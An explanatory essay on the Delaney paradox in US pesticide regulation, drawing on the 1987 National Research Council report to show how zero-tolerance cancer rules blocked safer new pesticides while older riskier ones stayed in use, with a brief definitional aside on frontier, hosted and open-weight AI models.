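# The Delaney paradox: how zero tolerance for new products can keep older, riskier ones in use, and whether it could happen with AI models

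## The Delaney Clause and how pesticide limits were set

The Delaney paradox is a problem in American food law, named after the Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision that barred regulators from deeming any food additive safe if it was found to cause cancer in people or animals. It raises the question of whether a rule that accepts no risk from new products can leave people exposed to more risk from old ones.

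In February 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides in the United States, asked for outside advice on the Delaney Clause. According to the introduction to *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the report that followed, EPA officials worried that by holding new pesticides to the clause, they might be shutting out lower-risk products and so protecting older ones that nobody had fully tested. The report was written by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, and the committee concluded that this was happening. The legal rules that made it possible worked as follows in the mid-1980s.

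### Registration and tolerances

Nobody could lawfully sell a pesticide until the EPA had registered it under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). The EPA registered each use of a pesticide on a particular crop separately, and the insecticide dimethoate had nearly 30 such uses. The manufacturer had to supply the data and show that the use would not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which FIFRA defined to take account of economic and social costs and benefits. The EPA could therefore register a pesticide with known risks if it benefited farmers and food prices enough. In theory, the manufacturer still had the burden of proof after registration, and the EPA could ask it to make its case again when new evidence came in.

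A separate law, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, governed pesticide residues on food. Under it, the EPA set tolerances, which are legal limits on the amount of a pesticide's residue on a given food. The law classed food as adulterated if it carried more residue than the tolerance allowed, or a residue that had no tolerance. The EPA would not register a pesticide for a food crop until it had granted every tolerance needed for that crop, so refusing a tolerance could block the registration.

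Raw foods came under section 408 of the food law, which Congress added in 1954. It required the agency to protect public health while considering the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply", so the agency could take a pesticide's benefits into account. *Regulating Pesticides in Food* explains that in practice it seldom did. If a pesticide caused no tumours in laboratory animals, EPA staff took the highest dose that had done the animals no visible harm, divided it by a safety factor (usually 100), and checked that a person's estimated intake fell below the result.

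For oncogenic pesticides, which cause benign or malignant tumours in animals or people, the staff estimated a lifetime cancer risk instead. The agency had never adopted a formal cut-off. The committee reviewed recent decisions and found that the agency rarely refused a tolerance when the estimated risk was below 1 in 1 million and rarely granted one when it was above 1 in 10,000. Between those levels, the agency generally looked for ways to reduce exposure and sometimes weighed the benefits.

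Processed foods came under section 409, which dates from 1958 and deals with food additives. Pesticide residues in processed food counted as additives because Congress had excluded only residues on raw crops from the definition. Under section 409, the applicant had to show with reasonable certainty that consumers would not be harmed, and the section did not mention benefits. *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* (Bauer, 1997) records that the EPA thought it could weigh benefits anyway. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which ran the rest of section 409, disagreed. The disagreement hardly mattered for oncogenic pesticides, because section 409 also contained the Delaney Clause, which did not allow benefits to be weighed.

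### What happened when residues concentrated

Most pesticide residues in processed food were not subject to section 409. A "flow-through" provision let a crop's raw-food tolerance also cover food processed from it, as long as the pesticide's concentration in the processed food did not exceed that tolerance. This is one reason the EPA had about 8,350 tolerances for raw foods and only about 150 for processed ones.

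Drying, milling and juicing can concentrate a pesticide because they remove water or separate parts of the crop, and the pesticide may stay behind in a smaller mass of food. As an invented example, suppose the tolerance on raw grapes is 10 parts per million, grapes at harvest usually carry 2, and drying triples the concentration. The raisins then carry 6, which is still under 10. The flow-through provision, read literally, covers them, and Bauer notes that the FDA had compared the level with the raw tolerance in this way before the EPA took over pesticide tolerances in 1970. The EPA instead considered only whether the concentration had increased. If it had, the raisins needed their own section 409 tolerance, which the agency would set at the raw tolerance times the concentration factor, here 30 parts per million.

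For a pesticide that caused no tumours, that meant another application and not much else. For an oncogenic one it meant refusal, and the refusal then travelled backwards through the system:

1. The Delaney Clause barred the section 409 tolerance for the raisins, whatever the size of the risk.
2. The EPA then refused the section 408 tolerance for fresh grapes too, under what it later called its coordination policy. Its stated reason, in Bauer's account, was that farmers could not know in advance whether their crop would go to the fresh market or to a processor.
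3. Without the raw-food tolerance, the agency's own regulations forbade it to register the pesticide for grapes at all.

Two of these three decisions fell under laws that required the EPA to balance risks against benefits. Some lawyers objected that the agency was applying the Delaney Clause to section 408, although Congress had not included it there.

Decisions now depended heavily on whether a food had a processed form, which the EPA determined from a list in its guidelines. The list included apples, grapes, potatoes and tomatoes, but not lettuce, meat or milk. It also left out peaches and pears, even though both are sold canned. So when the makers of the insecticide amitraz applied to have it approved for both apples and pears, the EPA refused apples under the clause and allowed pears. The agency estimated the cancer risk at about 1 in 1 million, a level it would normally have accepted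 on a raw food.

The EPA did once allow a pesticide on only the fresh portion of a crop. It let growers use the insecticide permethrin on fresh tomatoes from Florida, where 98 percent of the crop went to the fresh market, on condition that nobody processed the surplus. The committee doubted that many other growers could prove their crops would not be processed.

### The clause and its origin

The Delaney Clause said that no additive could be "deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer". The finding could come from people or animals eating the substance, or from other appropriate tests. The dose, the size of the risk and the value of the product made no difference. A rule that bars approval once a specified hazard is found is a zero-tolerance rule. The term is unrelated to a pesticide tolerance, which is the amount of residue legally allowed on food.

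Regulators still had some discretion in deciding whether a substance had been "found" to cause cancer. The EPA treated one well-conducted positive animal study as enough and counted benign tumours, while the FDA generally looked for malignant ones. The EPA also adopted a few narrow exceptions from the FDA, such as when the cancer risk came from a trace impurity rather than the pesticide itself.

The clause is named after James Delaney, a Democratic congressman from New York who had chaired a House investigation of chemicals in food in the early 1950s. According to the legislative history compiled for the National Research Council, the food additives bill came out of committee in July 1958 without his provision, but Delaney had talked the committee into adding it by the time the bill reached the House floor on 13 August. The FDA had opposed the clause, arguing that the bill already kept out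 hazardous additives and did not need to single out cancer, but its parent department dropped the objection. Only one member, A. L. Miller, the sponsor of the 1954 pesticide law, openly argued against it, saying it would be impossible to administer.

Congress seems to have seen pesticides as necessary and already covered by their own statute, and many additives as optional. The Council's history does not make clear whether members of Congress overlooked the conflict between the two standards or accepted it for Delaney's sake. Either way, nobody appears to have designed the rule with pesticides in mind.

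### Why 1978 separates old pesticides from new ones

The clause applied only to substances that had been found to cause cancer, so it could not block a pesticide that nobody had tested properly. It also applied to pesticides only where residues concentrated, and an agency without data on concentration would not know that a section 409 tolerance was needed. Both kinds of data were often missing for older products. When the EPA reviewed 115 pesticides used on food, most registered before 1980, only 23 percent fully met its requirements for tumour studies and 36 percent had no adequate study on file. The EPA had complete residue data for fewer than a quarter of all the pesticides used on food.

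In 1978 Congress amended FIFRA and required companies seeking registration to submit more data, so *Regulating Pesticides in Food* calls a pesticide "new" if it was registered in 1978 or later and "old" if it was registered earlier. A new active ingredient generally came with two valid tumour studies and usable residue data, which could give the EPA grounds to reject it under the Delaney Clause. From 1978 on, the EPA denied every application for a section 409 tolerance where the active ingredient was itself oncogenic, but at the time of the report it had never used the clause to revoke an existing tolerance.

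The date is a slightly rough convention. The EPA issued its testing standards in stages between 1975 and 1981 and made them final only in 1985, and elsewhere the committee describes pesticides from before 1972 as the worst tested. Some of the committee's figures also sort risk by the date of the tolerance, which can be much later than the date of the chemical. In 1981 the EPA began requiring modern data on old products to fill the gaps in what was known about them, and it expected tumour studies on nearly all food pesticides by 1990. Based on past experience, about one in five of the pesticides tested would prove oncogenic.

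### How the EPA calculated a cancer risk

The formula has two terms:

lifetime cancer risk = exposure × potency

The EPA calculated exposure to a pesticide from its tolerance, the legal limit on residue in a food. At a tolerance of 10 parts per million, a kilogram of apples may carry 10 milligrams of pesticide. The average American in the EPA's consumption data ate about 47 grams of apples and pears a day, which would contain 0.47 milligrams at that tolerance. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is a little under 0.007 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The EPA repeated this calculation for every food on which the pesticide was legal and added up the results.

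To estimate potency, researchers feed rats or mice far higher doses than any human diet contains and record how tumour rates rise with dose. A mathematical model then extends that relationship down to the tiny doses people eat. The slope of the line is the potency factor, Q* ("Q star"), and the EPA used the upper end of its 95 percent confidence range. Three pesticides from the committee's tables show how the two terms interact.

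| Pesticide | Exposure (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Potency (Q*) | Estimated extra cancers per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linuron, a herbicide | 0.00465 | 0.328 | about 1,520 |
| Glyphosate, a herbicide | 0.00463 | 0.000059 | about 0.3 |
| Captan, a fungicide | 0.206 | 0.0023 | about 474 |

Estimated dietary exposure to linuron and glyphosate was almost the same, but their estimated risks differed by a factor of more than 5,000. Captan is much less potent than linuron, but its estimated intake was about 44 times as high.

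An estimate of 1 in 1 million means that if a million people eat the residue every day for a 70-year lifetime, probably no more than one will get cancer, fatal or not, because of it. About one in four Americans could expect to get cancer anyway, so a risk of that size raises a person's chance from 25 percent to 25.0001 percent.

These estimates are deliberately high. They assume that growers treat every acre on which the pesticide is legal, that every residue is at the full tolerance, and that no dose is low enough to be harmless. Most residues are well below the tolerance. The estimates leave out some risks, including those from drinking water, untested breakdown products and interactions between pesticides in the same meal, but the committee thought they probably still overstated the true risk. It asked readers to look at how risk was distributed and to put little weight on any single figure.

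Comparing two pesticides under the same assumptions is safer than believing either number, but the assumptions overstate the risk of some pesticides more than others. Linuron made up about 1.5 percent, by weight, of the herbicide American farmers applied, yet the formula assumes they used it everywhere they legally could. The evidence that linuron causes cancer in people was also weak. The EPA rated it only a "possible" human carcinogen, and the committee said a fuller weighing of the evidence would probably change its estimate. Linuron still accounted for about a quarter of the total risk the committee calculated.

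### Frontier, hosted and open-weight models

Whether something similar could happen with artificial intelligence depends on which older models stay in use and who controls them. An AI model consists of parameters, numbers that a developer sets by training and that determine what the model produces. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so every frontier model eventually stops being one. Frontier models can be hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls, and the developer can change or withdraw it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and those copies can stay in use whatever the developer later does.

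## What the 1987 report found about old and new pesticides

A National Research Council committee estimated how much cancer risk Americans faced from pesticide residues in food, and how much of it the Delaney Clause could remove. Its main finding was that about 90 percent of the estimated risk came from tolerances set before 1978. The committee thought this was partly because of how the EPA applied the clause. The 90 percent figure holds up fairly well, but it isn't enough to show that the clause protected riskier products. The evidence for that comes mostly from a few individual decisions.

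### Who did the study and who paid for it

The EPA requested and paid for the research. Ray Thornton of the University of Arkansas led the committee of seventeen. Most members were academics, but Donald Bissing worked for FMC, Gail Pesyna worked for Du Pont and Dexter Sharp had retired from Monsanto. All three companies made pesticides.

The W. K. Kellogg Foundation, General Foods and eight chemical companies or their affiliates paid for the preparation of *Regulating Pesticides in Food*, according to its front matter. One of the eight was Rhone-Poulenc, whose application to sell a new fungicide for hops became the committee's clearest example of the Delaney clause blocking a safer product. This funding is a good reason to check the hops case carefully. It is a weaker reason to distrust the whole study, because the EPA supplied the risk data and the committee's main recommendation was to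 hold old pesticides to the same standard as new ones, which would have cost the makers of old ones a lot of business.

### How the committee estimated the risk

In October 1985 the EPA sent Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman from California, a list of 53 pesticides that it knew or suspected to cause tumors. They made up about 18 percent of the 289 pesticides in use on food. The committee adopted the list and treated the suspected ones as proven, because the EPA did the same when it set tolerances.

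The committee needed a potency factor to estimate a pesticide's risk, and the EPA had one for only 30 of the 53. The committee dropped asulam, a herbicide, because it had no food tolerances, and daminozide, a plant growth regulator, because it was not a herbicide, insecticide or fungicide. That left 28 pesticides: 11 fungicides, 10 herbicides and 7 insecticides. Insecticides had the weakest coverage, since 12 of the 19 on the list had no potency factor, although five of those 12 had already lost most of their uses.

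To estimate exposure, the committee used the EPA's new Tolerance Assessment System, a database that linked each tolerance to a government survey of what Americans ate in 1977 and 1978. It kept the EPA's worst-case assumptions about residues and acreage. It considered scaling each estimate by the share of the crop that farmers actually treated, but it had those data for only some crops, and a partial adjustment would have biased the comparison.

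The database listed 490 processed foods that might contain one of the 28 pesticides, and the EPA had set section 409 tolerances for 19 of those foods. For the other 471, the committee assumed the same residue level as on the raw crop, even though it expected processing to concentrate many of the residues.

The calculations are in *Estimates of Dietary Oncogenic Risks*, the third chapter of the National Academies Press report. The 28 risks added up to 5.84 extra cancers per thousand people. The committee warned that this sum was only a baseline for comparing pesticides and policies and did not describe anyone's real risk.

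Fungicides made up about 59 percent of the total estimated dietary cancer risk, herbicides 27 percent and insecticides 14 percent, even though fungicides were less than 10 percent by weight of the pesticides farmers applied. Ten pesticides on 15 foods accounted for nearly 80 percent of the risk. Tomatoes alone contributed 15 percent, mostly because of fungicides, and beef contributed 11 percent, mostly because of the herbicide linuron.

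### How much of the risk was old

The committee then sorted the risk by the date of the tolerance, but the fungicide and herbicide labels in its table of results are almost certainly swapped. In the version that National Academies Press published, the rows labelled "fungicides" add up to 1.55 extra cancers per thousand people and those labelled "herbicides" to 2.90. Elsewhere in the chapter, the totals are 3.46 for fungicides and 1.58 for herbicides. The error probably goes back to the original book, because the committee's text gives 97.7 percent as the share of fungicide risk from old tolerances, and that is the figure for herbicides.

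The table below gives the estimates with the labels corrected, in extra cancers per million people. The last column is the remainder, for tolerances that the committee could not date.

| Type of pesticide | Tolerances from before 1978 | Tolerances from 1978 to 1985 | Date unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungicides | 2,850 | 50 | 560 |
| Herbicides | 1,540 | 20 | 30 |
| Insecticides | 360 | 430 | 10 |
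| All | 4,750 | 500 | 600 |

The missing dates affect the bottom row, but the swapped labels don't. Tolerances from before 1978 account for about 81 percent of the total estimated risk, and newer ones for about 8.5 percent. The committee's figure of more than 90 percent matches the older tolerances' share of the risk that the committee could date.

Sorting the pesticides by age avoids the problem of missing dates. Of the 28 pesticides, 22 got their first tolerance before 1978, and those 22 accounted for about 93 percent of the estimated risk. Leaving out linuron, the largest single contributor, lowers their share only to 90 percent. Including daminozide, which got its first tolerance in 1967, raises the share to 97 percent, because its estimated risk of 8.3 per thousand was higher than that of the other 28 combined.

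Insecticides were the exception. More than half of their estimated risk came from newer tolerances, and nearly all of that came from permethrin, which got its first tolerance in 1978.

### Why old pesticides kept their tolerances

The committee found no clear basis in either the food law or FIFRA for treating the residues of old pesticides more leniently than those of new ones. Congress had grandfathered a few substances, letting them continue under earlier terms. Under the 1958 amendment, a substance that the FDA or the Department of Agriculture had already approved for a use in food did not count as a food additive. The committee looked for pesticide tolerances from 1954 to 1958 that might qualify and found none, though it could not rule them out. In practice, the EPA grandfathered old pesticides by not enforcing the Delaney clause against them.

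The EPA usually blamed a lack of data, and most of the older pesticides it had reviewed did lack a full set of tumour studies. Even less was known about processed foods. For the 53 suspect pesticides, *Regulating Pesticides in Food* counts 31 processed foods with section 409 tolerances and 778 without. The committee expected residues to concentrate in many of the 778, but the EPA did not yet have the measurements.

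Missing data cannot explain every case. The fungicide benomyl was one of the most thoroughly studied pesticides in use. The EPA and the manufacturer agreed that it caused tumours in animals and that it concentrated in some processed foods. Its section 409 tolerances appeared to violate the Delaney clause, but the EPA put off a decision while it collected public comments.

The EPA also left alone the tolerances for dicofol and chlorobenzilate, two old insecticides that concentrated in citrus oil. It reasoned that both were only weakly oncogenic and that people consumed very little citrus oil, so the data could not support a risk estimate. The committee took this to mean that the agency considered some risks too small to calculate, but the agency made no such exception when a company wanted approval for a new oncogenic pesticide.

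The committee doubted that the EPA could hold this position for long. Companies had to submit 154 long-term animal studies to the agency between 1986 and 1990, and within about five years the agency was due to make decisions on ten pesticides that accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the estimated risk.

### The six decisions that cited the clause

The committee asked the EPA to confirm when it had relied on the Delaney Clause, and the agency identified six applications for new tolerances in which it had specifically cited the clause.

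| Pesticide | Food or crop | Cause of the tumours | Estimated extra cancers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fosetyl Al, a fungicide | Hops | The pesticide | 1 in 100 million | Refused |
| Amitraz, an insecticide | Apples and pears | The pesticide | 1 in 1 million | Refused for apples, allowed for pears |
| Permethrin, an insecticide | Tomatoes | The pesticide | 1 in 10,000 | Refused, except for fresh tomatoes from Florida |
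| Dicamba, a herbicide | Sugarcane | A contaminant | 1 in 10 billion | Allowed |
| Cyromazine, an insecticide | Eggs and poultry | A breakdown product | 1 in 100 million | Allowed |
| Thiodicarb, an insecticide | Cotton | A breakdown product | 1 in 100 million | Allowed |

The hops case best fits the paradox. Fosetyl Al controls downy mildew and other plant diseases. European growers already used it widely, but in the United States it was legal only on pineapples. In 1983 Rhone-Poulenc applied for tolerances on hops. Drying the hops after picking concentrated the residue, and fosetyl Al had caused tumours in animals, although the effect was weak. The EPA therefore cited the clause and refused the tolerances for both raw and dried hops.

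The agency put the risk of the hops tolerance at 1 in 100 million or less. The committee's estimate for pineapples, on which the fungicide was already legal, was higher, at about 3 in 100 million. American hop growers widely used EBDCs (ethylenebisdithiocarbamates), a family of older fungicides that includes mancozeb and maneb. The estimated risk from EBDCs was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the risk the EPA had refused to accept.

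Most of that gap comes from exposure. The EPA's potency factor for the EBDCs was only about four times as high as the one for fosetyl Al, so the rest of the difference must reflect a much higher estimate of how much EBDC residue people eat. Exposure is the less certain half of the calculation, but the EBDC estimate would have to be at least 1,000 times too high relative to the one for fosetyl Al for the two products to have equal risk. Errors that large are possible in this kind of work, but to reverse the order they would have to affect one product's estimate far more than the other's.

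The EPA approved dicamba, cyromazine and thiodicarb under exceptions it had taken over from the FDA. The tumours linked to dicamba came from a contaminant, dimethylnitrosamine, so the EPA could judge the contaminant by the size of its risk. Thiodicarb does not cause tumours itself, but animals that eat treated feed convert it into acetamide, which causes tumours at very high doses. The EPA calculated that meat could contain 90 parts per billion of acetamide before the risk reached 1 in 1 million, and it expected a level of 1.8. Thiodicarb, cyromazine and fosetyl Al had about the same estimated risk, but the EPA refused only fosetyl Al, because the pesticide itself was the oncogen.

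Amitraz is a weaker example than it first appears. It got its first tolerance in 1968, so by the committee's definition the application was for a new use of an old pesticide. The EPA refused new uses under the clause regardless of the chemical's age.

It is also hard to show that the refusal left people who ate apples worse off. Subtracting the fungicides from the committee's total for apples leaves a cancer risk of about 5 in 1 million for all the insecticides and herbicides it assessed. Azinphos-methyl, an established insecticide for apples and pears, had an estimated risk of about 2 in 1 billion across all 78 of its food uses. Replacing it with amitraz would have raised the cancer estimate. The committee counted only cancer, so the comparison leaves out any other harm from either product.

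Permethrin does not fit the paradox, because an ordinary risk limit would probably have stopped it too. Its estimated risk on tomatoes was about 1 in 10,000, roughly the level at which the EPA usually refused tolerances for raw food as well. That was twice the combined risk of all the insecticides the committee assessed on tomatoes, which was about 5 in 100,000.

The clause may even have done some good in permethrin's case. The EPA first refused to allow permethrin on corn and soybeans because residues concentrated in the processed products. The label was then changed to make farmers wait longer between spraying and harvest. This brought the residue on the raw crop below the level that standard tests could detect, and the EPA granted the tolerances. As a result, consumers got less of the insecticide than they would have under the original application.

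Besides causing refusals, the clause led some companies not to apply at all. The EPA gave the committee a list of pesticides for which it believed companies had withdrawn or abandoned applications because of the clause. The committee thought the real number was higher, partly because applicants had to pay a fee whatever the outcome. The list includes fosetyl Al, but also captan, benomyl and the EBDCs, which are old fungicides with much higher estimated risks. The clause therefore sometimes limited older products too, and approving new uses for them could well have increased the total risk.

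### Four alternative rules

To see what a different law might achieve, the committee applied four hypothetical rules to the existing tolerances, without endorsing any of them. Two were zero-tolerance rules, which revoked the tolerance for any pesticide found to be oncogenic. The other two used a negligible-risk standard, which here permitted a risk below one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime for each pesticide on each crop.

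The rules also covered different foods. One zero-tolerance rule and one negligible-risk rule covered all foods. The other two applied directly only to processed foods, but if a processed food failed, the raw crop lost its tolerance too. The results are in the report's fifth chapter, *Comparing the Impact of the Scenarios* (National Academies Press).

| Cut in total estimated risk | All foods | Processed foods and their parent crops |
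|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | 100 percent | 55 percent |
| Negligible risk | 98 percent | 36 percent |

The committee emphasised that allowing only negligible risk on all foods would remove 98 percent of the estimated risk, while zero tolerance on processed foods and their parent crops would remove 55 percent. Of the four rules, the second is the closest to the Delaney Clause. The other 45 percent or so of the risk came from foods that the EPA did not recognise as having a processed form, including all meat, milk and poultry. About half of the herbicide risk and 40 percent of the insecticide risk came from animal products.

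Linuron shows the effect most clearly. Much of its estimated risk came from beef, potatoes and pork, so the zero-tolerance rule for processed foods would have removed only 36 percent of it, while the negligible-risk rule for all foods would have removed 99 percent. The zero-tolerance rule would have removed 30 percent of the risk from metolachlor, another herbicide, whose total risk was only about 1.4 in 1 million. The negligible-risk rule would not have affected metolachlor.

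When both kinds of rule covered the same foods, zero tolerance removed more risk than tolerating a little. The gap between 98 and 55 in the table arises because those two rules cover different foods, so it does not show that tolerating a little risk protects people better than tolerating none.

The negligible-risk standard reduces risk nearly as much as zero tolerance, with much less disruption. Applying it to all foods would have revoked 32 percent of the tolerances for the 28 pesticides, about 1,500 fewer than under zero tolerance. Zero tolerance would have removed pesticides that accounted for 45 percent of all spending on herbicides, insecticides and fungicides, and 90 percent of spending on fungicides alone. The committee used spending as a rough measure of benefit, which ignores how easily farmers could switch to something else.

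A negligible-risk standard limited the risk from each pesticide on each crop, so many small permitted risks could add up to a total that was not negligible. The remaining 2 percent of the committee's total comes to about 120 extra cancers per million people.

All four calculations assume that the EPA would immediately bring every old tolerance into line. It was reviewing 10 to 20 major pesticides a year and would have needed perhaps a decade to review the 150 most widely used on food. The modeled zero-tolerance rule for processed foods was also stricter than the law, because it barred any residue, whether or not it had concentrated. The actual clause could therefore have removed at most about 55 percent of the estimated risk, even if fully enforced against old pesticides.

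### What the 90 percent figure does not show

The committee said so little of the risk came from newer tolerances partly because of how the EPA had applied the Delaney Clause, and partly because the few oncogenic pesticides registered since 1978 were generally less risky than older ones. If that difference was large enough, most of the risk would have come from old pesticides even without the clause. Old pesticides also outnumbered newer ones, making up 22 of the 28 in the calculation.

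The two reasons are hard to separate because the estimates are based on what the law permitted. Some newer pesticides were more potent than older ones. The herbicide ethalfluralin, which got its first tolerance in 1982, had a higher potency factor than any of the 11 fungicides, and cypermethrin, a 1984 insecticide, was slightly more potent than the EBDCs. Both had low estimated risks because their estimated exposure was low. Cypermethrin had 7 permitted food uses and ethalfluralin had 18, while maneb had 56 and zineb, another of the EBDCs, had 83.

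A pesticide may have been permitted on only a few crops because its manufacturer was interested only in those, or because the Delaney clause kept it off others. The second reason may apply to cypermethrin, which is on the EPA's list of abandoned applications. The clause itself could therefore be part of the reason newer pesticides looked less risky, but the committee's figures don't show how large a part.

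The 90 percent figure does show that screening new products, however strictly, could not have removed much of the existing risk. Showing that the clause raised the total risk would require knowing what farmers would have used if the EPA had approved the products it rejected. The committee's evidence on this was the hops case and some hypothetical calculations about farmers switching between fungicides.

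### If the risk estimates are far too high

Critics of these estimates have focused on exposure. Lois Gold, Bruce Ames and colleagues (1997), in *Pesticide Residues in Food*, compared conflicting cancer estimates for the same pesticides and found that most of the disagreement came from how exposure was estimated. Estimates based on legal limits were far higher than those based on the FDA's measurements of residues in food as people eat it.

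The committee's own numbers support the criticism. For eight combinations of crop and pesticide type, it knew roughly how much of the crop farmers treated. Adjusting for this cut the estimate for tomato fungicides from 823 extra cancers per million people to 83, for apple fungicides from 318 to 43, and for corn herbicides from 50 to about 1. The estimate for potato fungicides fell only by half.

The estimates were probably too high by a larger factor for old pesticides than for new ones, which would make the old share too high as well. The committee noted that the raw-food tolerances for most oncogenic fungicides predated modern residue data and were well above the levels found on crops, while the tolerances for corn, soybean and cotton pesticides were generally newer and more accurate. If the estimates for old pesticides were ten times too high and those for new ones were correct, the old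 share would fall from 93 percent to about 56 percent.

The committee could have underestimated some risks, because it assumed that processing did not concentrate residues. It tested that assumption on tomatoes. If raw tomatoes carried half the legal limit and processing concentrated the residue tenfold, the estimated risk from tomato fungicides would more than double. If they carried a tenth of the limit instead, the estimated risk would fall by about half.

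The 98 percent figure depends more on the size of the risk estimates than the 55 percent figure does. Shrinking every estimate by the same factor leaves the 55 percent unchanged but puts more pesticides below a fixed limit of 1 in 1 million, so a negligible-risk rule revokes fewer tolerances. The committee's crop-by-crop results, which allowed for the acreage treated, give some reason to doubt its belief that the relative effectiveness of the two rules would stay the same. On potatoes, the negligible-risk rule would at first have revoked the tolerance for only one fungicide, which carried about 68 percent of the potato fungicide risk. On peanuts, it would have revoked none.

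Two findings do not depend much on the size of the risk estimates. The EPA used the clause to refuse new oncogenic products but never to revoke an old tolerance, and fosetyl Al would very probably have been a safer fungicide for hops than the EBDCs. The harm done by refusing fosetyl Al does depend on the estimates. If they were all 1,000 times too high, the EBDCs on hops would have carried a risk of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, and refusing the safer product would have done almost no harm.

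## When blocking a new product raises total risk

Refusing a safer product does harm only if people end up exposed to something riskier because of the refusal. That probably happened with hops, where growers already relied on the EBDC fungicides, but it needn't happen every time a strict rule turns a product away. A ban on something new raises total risk when four conditions hold:

1. The older product escapes the rule. The law may exempt it, the regulator may not enforce the rule against it, or nobody may have collected the data that would bring the rule into play.
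2. The new product is less risky than the older one in the same use.
3. People would use the new product instead of the older one, at least some of the time.
4. Nothing else removes the older product in the meantime, such as a separate regulatory decision, a better competitor or pests that become resistant to it.

A rule that meets all four conditions causes entrenchment, meaning it keeps the older product in use longer, or in greater quantity, than if the new one had been allowed.

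The second and third conditions trade off against each other. The displacement rate is the number of units of the older product's use that disappear for each unit of the new product's use. Allowing one unit of the new product adds that unit's risk, and it takes away the older product's risk multiplied by the displacement rate. A ban on the new product therefore raises total risk when

displacement rate × old risk per use > new risk per use

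Dividing both sides by the old risk gives the break-even displacement rate, the new risk divided by the old. To avoid raising total risk, a product half as risky as the old one has to replace at least one old unit for every two sold, while a product a thousandth as risky has to replace only one for every thousand sold.

The number of people who would buy the new product doesn't appear in the inequality because it affects how much harm or good the ban does, not whether the ban is harmful or good. The first and fourth conditions determine how long the effect lasts. If farmers were going to drop the old product next year anyway, the ban adds extra risk for only one year.

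### The hops figures

The estimated lifetime cancer risk was 1 in 100 million for fosetyl Al and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for the EBDCs. The table shows extra cancers per 100 million people over a lifetime, counting the whole American hop crop as one unit of use.

| Displacement rate | Risk removed with the EBDCs | Risk added by fosetyl Al | Effect of the ban on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
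| 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | Raises it by 999 to 9,999 |
| 0.5 | 500 to 5,000 | 1 | Raises it by 499 to 4,999 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Lowers it by 1 |

The ban reduces risk only if fosetyl Al would replace almost none of the older fungicide. The break-even rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so on these estimates approval would have been the safer choice if even one hop field in a thousand had switched. Nobody measured how many growers would have switched, but the share would almost certainly have been higher than that.

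Now suppose the old fungicide carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the new one is twice as risky. If the new product replaces the old one completely, approval adds 2 in 100,000 and removes 1, so the ban prevents a net increase of 1 in 100,000. At a displacement rate of 0.5 it prevents an increase of 1.5 in 100,000, and at zero, 2 in 100,000. The ban keeps total risk lower in every case, because approval would leave it unchanged only if each field treated with the new product displaced two fields of the old one.

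Something like this was true of the insecticide amitraz on apples. Its estimated risk was about 500 times that of the established insecticide azinphos-methyl, so its break-even displacement rate against azinphos-methyl was about 500. Amitraz could still have lowered total risk if growers had used it in place of something much riskier, so the comparison has to be with whatever the new product would replace. If it would replace several products, the old risk in the inequality is the average of their risks, weighted by how much of each it would replace.

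### The committee's hypothetical cases

The National Research Council committee gave three short examples, rather than an inequality, in *The Current System*, a chapter of the National Academies report. It claimed only that the law could raise cancer risk "at least in the short term".

In the first example, two pesticides work about equally well on apples. Pesticide X is a known oncogen, and pesticide Y is a weaker one. X doesn't concentrate in any processed apple product, but Y does slightly, so Y loses its tolerances and its registration for apples under the Delaney Clause. Growers switch to X and the cancer risk goes up.

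Y is already on the market in this example, so the result would be the same even if the EPA enforced the clause equally on old and new products. X survives because it doesn't concentrate, a physical property unrelated to how dangerous it is. Craig Osteen, an agricultural economist at the US Department of Agriculture, thought the paradox was most likely to occur in this situation, where an older material doesn't concentrate and a newer one does (*Pesticide Regulation Issues*, 1994).

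In the second example, a company applies to register a new pesticide that shows weak signs of causing tumours. Two pesticides already registered for the same crop are fairly potent oncogens. The application stalls in a long dispute over whether a breakdown product causes the tumours and whether it concentrates in processed food. Nobody refuses the new pesticide, but the two old ones stay in use during the dispute. The committee wrote that the EPA had cases of this kind pending.

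The hops figures allow a rough estimate of the risk such a delay adds. If risk builds up evenly over a 70-year lifetime, a two-year delay adds 2/70 of the difference in lifetime risk between the old and new products. That is between about 3 in 10 million and 3 in 1 million if the new product would have fully replaced the old one. The lower figure is below the level the EPA usually treated as negligible for a raw food, and the higher one is above it. For any one crop, the delay matters much only if the dispute is long or the old product is much riskier.

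In the committee's third example, refusing a new pesticide affects the EPA's later review of an old one. Under FIFRA, the agency weighs the old pesticide's benefits, which depend on what farmers would use without it. To use invented numbers, suppose the old pesticide saves growers $500 an acre compared with spraying nothing, and a new one would save them $450. Cancelling the old one costs growers $50 an acre if they can buy the new one, but $500 if the EPA has refused it. The old pesticide's risk is the same in both cases, but its benefits appear ten times as large when the new one is unavailable.

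The fourth condition therefore depends partly on the ban. Refusing a substitute makes the regulator less likely to remove the old product later, so the old product can stay in use longer than anyone expected at the time of the refusal. Osteen made the same point about existing products: taking the lower-risk ones off the market raises the economic value of the riskier ones that remain. He also noted that the EPA had recently kept some uses of the EBDCs because the alternative fungicides carried risks of their own. It is unclear whether a product that the clause had kept out would have changed that decision.

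### Why a new product may displace little

The displacement rate barely affects the hops result only because the two risks are so far apart. If a new product is, say, a third or a half as risky as the one it competes with, whether blocking it raises total risk depends on the displacement rate, and there were reasons to expect a low rate for fungicides.

Fungicides from the 1940s and 1950s still dominated the market in 1987. They were cheap, worked against many diseases, had low acute toxicity and rarely led to resistance, according to the National Research Council's *Pesticide Innovation and the Economic Effects of Implementing the Delaney Clause* (1987), another chapter of the committee's report. Only four fungicides introduced in the previous 15 years had taken more than 5 percent of sales for any food crop.

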